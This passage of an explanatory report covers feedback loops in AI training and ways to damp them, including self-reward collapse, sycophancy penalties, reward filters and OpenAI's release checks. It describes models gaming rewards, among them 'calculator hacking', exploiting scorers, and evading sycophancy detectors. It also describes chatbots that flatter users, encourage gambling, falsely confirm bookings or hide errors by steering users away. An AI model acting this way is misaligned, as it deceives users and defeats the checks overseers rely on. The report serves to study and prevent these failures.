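The two results are compatible because the teams froze different things. A frozen answer key allows only one answer per question, which leaves the model little to exploit. A frozen confidence scorer gives high scores to any predictable text, so the model can search for text that the scorer overrates. Freezing a self-reward removes the feedback loop, but this helps only if the frozen reward is hard to exploit.

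### Where self-reward keeps working

Self-reward is safest on a small set of problems. He et al. trained a model for 600 steps with voting as the reward. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more, and this held across different random seeds. It did not collapse even when nearly all the votes on a set of 32 problems were wrong, and its accuracy on other tests still improved.

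A likely reason is that a model can quickly settle on one answer to each of 32 problems. All its answers to a problem then earn the same reward, and because training works by comparing them, the model has nothing left to learn from. A large collection keeps supplying questions the model hasn't settled, which makes it more rewarding to give the same answer to every question. This may be why test-time training, which often uses a few dozen problems, has produced some of the best results.

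Easy questions also help prevent collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, they saw no collapse in three passes through it. They could select these problems without an answer key by choosing the ones on which the model's answers agreed most.

Some remedies bring in information from outside the loop:

- **Early stopping.** Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
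- **Checking with a tool.** In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tool checks the answers before the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.
- **Easily checked tasks.** He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge their own solutions. The judgments became less accurate around step 200 as the model exploited them, but they partly recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

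The last of these is still self-reward, but adding up a few numbers is much easier than finding the right combination. The base model also needed a suitable prompt for checking its work, but a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both prompts the team tried.

Another proposal, in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to reward an answer only when agreement is strong, and to mark some other answers as wrong. This should filter out doubtful votes early in training but offers less protection later, because training itself strengthens the agreement behind wrong answers.

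Researchers still can't reliably predict when self-reward will work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question unsettled and notes that some reported gains may come from contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. As a practical guide, He et al. suggest training a model by voting under harsh settings to see how long it lasts before collapsing. Their seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from later training with an answer key.

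### Model collapse from generated text

"Model collapse" usually refers to a different problem, the decline that occurs when developers train new models on text generated by older ones. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2024. According to the summary in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), they found that the rare parts of the original data disappear and the model drifts towards a degenerate version of the rest.

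A feedback loop can eliminate rare words even without a reward. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the word never appears. If the next model learns only from that text, it will never use the word, and neither will its successors. Chance can reduce a rare word's frequency to zero, and the word can't return from there, so common words gain share even if nobody prefers them. The same thing would happen to an ad whose exposure depended only on the previous day's clicks.

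The process can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that, in a simple model of text, the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text. A word that appeared 100 times would last about ten times as long as one that appeared ten times.

The main reply is that developers can keep the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse occurred when generated data replaced the real data, but not when the two accumulated together. Keeping all the data resembles Pólya's urn, where each new draw changes the mix less as the urn fills. In the statistical model used in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024), collapse is unavoidable with generated data alone, and avoidable with a mixture only if the amount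 of generated data stays below a limit.

Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far these findings apply to self-reward. In their experiments, the problems were real and the model supplied only the labels. Adding more human text would not change a reward based on agreement. The closer equivalent would be to mix in problems with known answers. Both Shafayat's team and the Intuitor team suggest this but did not test it.

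## How can amplifying feedback be damped?

Developers can weaken a self-reinforcing loop at four points: when they record people's reactions, turn those reactions into a reward, update the model, and decide whether to release it. Some methods stop the reactions from feeding back into training, while others only lower the loop gain or give staff more time to notice a problem.

### Correcting for what people saw

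Exposure correction compares items by the share of showings that led to a click, instead of by total clicks. Suppose a site shows ad A 900 times and gets 45 clicks, and shows ad B 100 times and gets 5. If the site divides its space in proportion to clicks, it will keep giving A nine tenths of it, even though readers clicked on each ad 5 per cent of the time it appeared. An equivalent method, inverse weighting, divides each click by the probability that the site would show that ad. A click on A then counts as 1.11 and a click on B as 10, so both ads total 50.

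Showing an ad more often does not, on average, raise its corrected score, so the correction breaks the loop. But the corrected score is noisy when an ad has been shown only a few times. Even if B's true click rate is 5 per cent, there is about a one in eight chance that 100 showings will produce eight or more clicks, which would make B look at least 60 per cent better than A. Over 900 showings, chance almost never produces a rate that high.

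The estimates get noisier as the site shows an ad less often. If the site shows an ad once in 1,000 page views, each click on it counts as 1,000. Over 1,000 views, the ad's corrected total will be zero about 95 per cent of the time and at least 1,000 the rest of the time, when it should be 50. Engineers can cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias towards popular ads.

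An ad that never appears has no click rate, so exposure correction also needs random exploration, in which the system makes some choices by chance. Bottou and colleagues combined correction and exploration at Bing. Their reweighting removes the effect of the system's own choices from the logged data, provided the log records how likely each choice was.

Exploration can reduce clicks. If B's true rate is only 2 per cent and the site picks between the two ads at random on a tenth of its page views, it gets about 3 per cent fewer clicks than if it always showed A.

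Exploration without correction may not be enough. If two equally good ads get space according to raw clicks with k = 1.5, choosing at random a tenth of the time lowers the loop gain near an even split from 1.5 to 1.35. That is still above one, and the leading ad ends up with about 93 per cent of the page. The site would have to choose at random more than a third of the time to bring the gain below one.

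Engineers also have to correct for the right kind of exposure. The algorithm in the 2016 paper could show two ads equally often and still favour one by setting it in larger type. Dividing clicks by the number of showings would not correct for this, so engineers would have to estimate how likely readers are to notice each size. Correction also doesn't help if seeing an item makes people want it more, because the click rate then rises too. In the DeepMind simulation, even random recommendations from a fixed pool did not stop users' interests from becoming more and more extreme.

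A chatbot developer can reweight users instead of ads. In the earlier example, a chatbot's users were evenly split over flattery until some of the critics left, which raised the approval rate for the same flattering answer from 60 to 66 per cent. Giving the two groups equal weight again would return the rate to 60 per cent. But the developer would need to know which group each user belongs to, and the critics who stay may mind flattery less than those who left.

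### Fixing the reward in advance

Amodei and colleagues suggested a defence called reward pretraining, which they considered particularly suited to feedback loops. The developer trains the reward function before the system starts acting, then freezes it. After that, the system's output cannot make the reward function favour a habit more strongly. When a model supplied its own reward by voting, freezing the votes made training much more stable.

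A reward fixed in advance can't learn anything further, a drawback noted in the 2016 paper. This matters for a chatbot because its conversations change. One of the reward models for Meta's social chatbot became much less accurate within a month.

Freezing the reward also preserves any fault it already has. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users followed the same instructions in every round, and models still learned to encourage gambling and drug use. A developer who suspects the reward is wrong therefore has to change what the reward measures.

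One option is to measure satisfaction later, as OpenAI said it would after withdrawing the April 2025 update. Waiting helps when the harm takes time to appear, as when a chatbot falsely claims to have made a booking.

The 2016 paper describes a way to use a slow, laborious judgment without waiting for it every time. Its cleaning robot would get its real reward from a detailed inspection, but only a small fraction of the time. Between inspections, the robot would learn which easily observed signals predict the result. Hiding a mess under the rug might please the user at first glance, but it would stop that first reaction from predicting the real reward, so the robot would have a reason to avoid it. A chatbot developer could similarly survey a small sample of users weeks after a conversation, then train a model to predict their answers.

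Han and colleagues found that their model of heart reactions predicted live results well, but they warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. Retention is also a doubtful measure of satisfaction, because people may return to a chatbot they have come to depend on.

### Combining signals without letting one win

A combination of several rewards may be harder to exploit than a single reward. Amodei and colleagues propose using their average, their minimum or some other combination, but caution that the same bad behavior may raise all of them together.

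The way the signals are combined can change which answer wins. In the earlier invented example, OpenAI's primary signal gave a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings gave them 5 and 9. With a weighted average, the flattering answer wins if users' ratings have enough weight. It also wins if each answer is judged by its lower score, because its lower score is 6 and the candid answer's is 5. But if an answer must score at least 7 on the primary signal before users' ratings count, the candid answer wins no matter how much weight those ratings have.

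Han and colleagues suggest a floor of this kind for Meta's assistant. They had added the rewards together, and helpfulness fell by about 4 per cent with a lower weight on hearts and 16 per cent with a higher one. They chose between weights by trying several, and considered the milder version a healthy balance. To prevent the needless goodbyes, they propose optimising for hearts only while the helpfulness score stays high, which should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but block one in the middle of a conversation.

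They did not test the idea, and its success would depend on the helpfulness model, because flattering answers will clear the floor if the model scores them too highly. Among the answers that clear it, training would still favour the ones people like best.

The team had more success preventing a shortcut it identified before training. Reward models often favour long answers, so the team made sure that the heart model's scores had little to do with length. The length of the trained assistant's answers then changed by no more than 2 per cent. This approach works for any fault that engineers can name and measure in advance, but saying goodbye was not one of those faults at Meta.

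Capping the reward addresses a different problem, in which a few answers get extreme scores. In the earlier example, one agreeable answer in ten scored far above the rest, and strong training raised agreement from 20 to 39 per cent. With every score capped at 1, the same training would have lowered agreement from 20 to 17 per cent. A cap does not help when the reward favours the wrong behaviour by a modest amount every time. Amodei and colleagues note that it would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

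### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction aimed at sycophancy itself. When a prompt contains a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with it. The aim is to stop training from increasing agreement while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. The right size for the penalty is

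λ = max{0, ln(m₁/m₀)/β}

where β is the strength of training. To find m₁, the developer takes the agreeable answers that the starting model writes, multiplies each one's reward by β, raises e to that power, and averages the results. m₀ is the same average for the answers that correct the mistake. In words, the penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of these averages, divided by the strength of training, or zero if the result is negative.

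If every agreeable answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, the penalty is 0.5. In the example with the rare high-scoring answer, the penalty is about 0.94 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.1, because such gentle training would not have increased agreement. A developer who trains harder therefore has to recalculate the penalty. Recalculating it each round would also damp a loop, because the penalty would rise to match any increase in reward from users' growing taste for agreement, and agreement would stay at its starting level.

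The result is the unique solution closest to ordinary training under this constraint, but the proof assumes perfect optimisation. Shapira and colleagues call their analysis of the remedy theoretical. They cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing the best of several answers.

The harder part is detecting agreement. A developer could use another language model as a judge, train a small classifier, or read the signal from the model's internal activity. All of these make mistakes, and a model trained against a detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for arithmetic but much less so for a business plan or a quarrel with a friend. The penalty also only prevents an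 increase in sycophancy, so it would not reduce any that the model had picked up before preference training.

### Filters that moved the problem

Developers can also try to remove bad examples from the training data. An outside judge can easily see, for instance, that a model should not be trained on advice to keep gambling, even if a user gave it a thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini veto harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale on which it rejected anything above 2. In another variant, they kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do.

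The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined. In the booking setting, one filter led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steer users away from booking. A user would probably discover a false confirmation eventually, but might never suspect that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to hide an error.

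In the therapy and political settings, the judge filtered out most of the harmful conversations, but training still made the model harmful. The model learned from borderline conversations that the judge had considered acceptable. Users' ratings still favored the most indulgent of the remaining answers, so training kept pushing the model toward indulgence.

Adding ordinary safety data did little better. The team mixed two public collections of safety preferences into every round. Harmful behaviour persisted in the therapy setting even when these made up up to 75 per cent of the training data, although the models scored better on standard tests.

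Meta had a milder version of the problem. Its heart model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

### Staying close to a fixed model

Whether a KL penalty damps a loop depends on which reference model the developer uses in later rounds.

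Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 20 per cent of the time, and the first round of training adds 0.5 to the log-odds of agreement. Suppose also that users respond to what they see, so each unit added to the log-odds after that raises the scaled advantage of agreement by 0.5. The table compares a penalty for moving away from the original model with one for moving away from the latest model. In the last column, training is half as strong.

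| Round | Original model as reference | Latest model as reference | Latest model, half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| 2 | 35% | 47% | 30% |
| 3 | 37% | 73% | 39% |
| 4 | 39% | 94% | 51% |
| 5 | 40% | 99% | 66% |

If the original model is the reference, each round starts again from 20 per cent agreement, and only the users' response carries over. The loop gain is 0.5, so agreement settles at about 40 per cent. If the latest model is the reference, each round adds its shift to all the earlier ones, and the gain is 1.5. In general, if users' response alone gives a gain of c, using the latest model as the reference raises it to 1 + c, which is above one however weakly users respond.

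A strong enough penalty brings the gain below one if the reference is fixed, but only slows the growth if the reference moves. In the moving case, a penalty that halves the effect of each round delays 99 per cent agreement from round five to round nine.

A fixed reference also has drawbacks. The penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, so a developer who wants to keep improving a model has a reason to reset the reference. The model also tends to keep the reference's faults. A KL penalty does not prevent reward hacking within a single round either. Han and colleagues used one, and their assistant still learned to say goodbye. In self-reward training, He and colleagues adjusted the penalty along with other settings, but their small model still eventually collapsed.

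Updating less often gives staff more time, but updating more often may also help. Cursor releases new versions of its coding agent as often as every five hours, which Jackson and colleagues say keeps the training data close to the current model's own behaviour. They argue that training on older data would make the model more likely to take a habit past the point where it helps. Long gaps also give users more time to adapt between rounds, which could raise the gain of each round. Small, frequent updates may therefore be safer than large, rare ones, but only if someone checks each update before the next, as Cursor does.

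### Stopping or reversing a release

Developers can use a release test to catch a fault without knowing whether a feedback loop or a wrong reward caused it. But if the test allows each version to be 2 points more sycophantic than the one before, ten releases could add 20 points without failing. Comparing every version with the same early model avoids this, for the same reason that a fixed reference makes a KL penalty more effective.

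The score a developer trains on is a poor basis for deciding which updates to release. Han and colleagues recommend using their heart model to block updates that users would like less, but only together with separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Used alone, the heart model would have selected the version that kept saying goodbye.

OpenAI researchers have tested a more realistic check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. They counted how often the new answers broke various rules. Because the prompts are a random sample of real use, the count also serves as a forecast of how often the model will break those rules after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's reasoning models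 between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools.

For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold after a release, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. It was less accurate at predicting exact rates, and overall it did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. The team traces most of the method's large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

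OpenAI says developers could use the method to forecast any property of a released model, which would include sycophancy. But the replayed users wrote their messages in response to an older model, so the simulation cannot show how people will adapt to the new one. One comparison suggests that this limitation matters less than expected from one version to the next. When the team replaced conversations from GPT-5.2 with conversations from GPT-5.4, the forecast rates changed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Shifts in the same direction at every release would still add up.

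To detect slower changes, a company can keep a random group of users on an old model for several months, then have them and users of the newer versions rate the same answers. If users of the newer versions had come to reward flattery more than the held-out group did, the company would have evidence that its releases were changing their tastes. However, the held-out users would miss improvements, including safety fixes.

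A staged rollout starts with a small share of users, which limits how many people a bad version reaches. It helps only if staff measure the right thing at each stage. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update was in effect a first stage, and the update passed because users liked it.

If a company releases a bad version, a rollback restores the old model, but the ratings people gave the bad version remain in the company's records. Some of those ratings may have rewarded the behaviour that led to the rollback. Unless staff exclude ratings of the bad version, the next training run can reinforce that behaviour.

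### What OpenAI has changed since April 2025

In its second post about the failed update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to expert testers. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model before its release. It also promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

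The clearest evidence of a change is OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later. It reports that the company had a grader score answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations, then used the score as a reward in training. This method resembles the agreement penalty but can also push sycophancy below its starting level. OpenAI considered it more effective than changing the system prompt, which it had done as an emergency measure in April.

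| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early live tests, GPT-5's main model gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less often among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI does not say whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test results. If it did, some of the gain could come from sycophantic answers that the grader missed. The tests also did not cover every situation, since Bensal and colleagues later found that notes from a memory system could make GPT-5.2 much more sycophantic.

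OpenAI kept learning from users' reactions. GPT-5 included a router that decides which model answers each message, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as how often people switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. The correctness signal gives the router some protection against simply choosing whichever model people like.

OpenAI then extended its tests to related harms. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and reports that answers falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 per cent less common.

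Sycophancy has since become harder for outsiders to track. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's August 2026 models, has a section on sycophancy among its safety tests. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but readers cannot compare the newer models with GPT-5's score of 0.052.

Both cards do include long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. This improves on tests of single answers because the conversation changes in response to the model. The table shows the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules in the August results. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use.

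| Topic | Previous model (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the fall on self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, because live tests had shown no increase in undesirable answers on any of the three topics. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disagreement.

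The decision resembles the one in April 2025, when good live results also outweighed a warning. But in April 2025, OpenAI relied on whether people liked the answers, which was close to what it had trained the model to achieve. In August 2026, it looked at whether the answers were harmful, which is a better check on a loop, although a live test may include too few conversations about self-harm to reveal a small increase in harmful answers.

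OpenAI has also become more explicit about the limits of such tests. In a note added that September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI was still working on sycophancy in October, when the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that the company was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.
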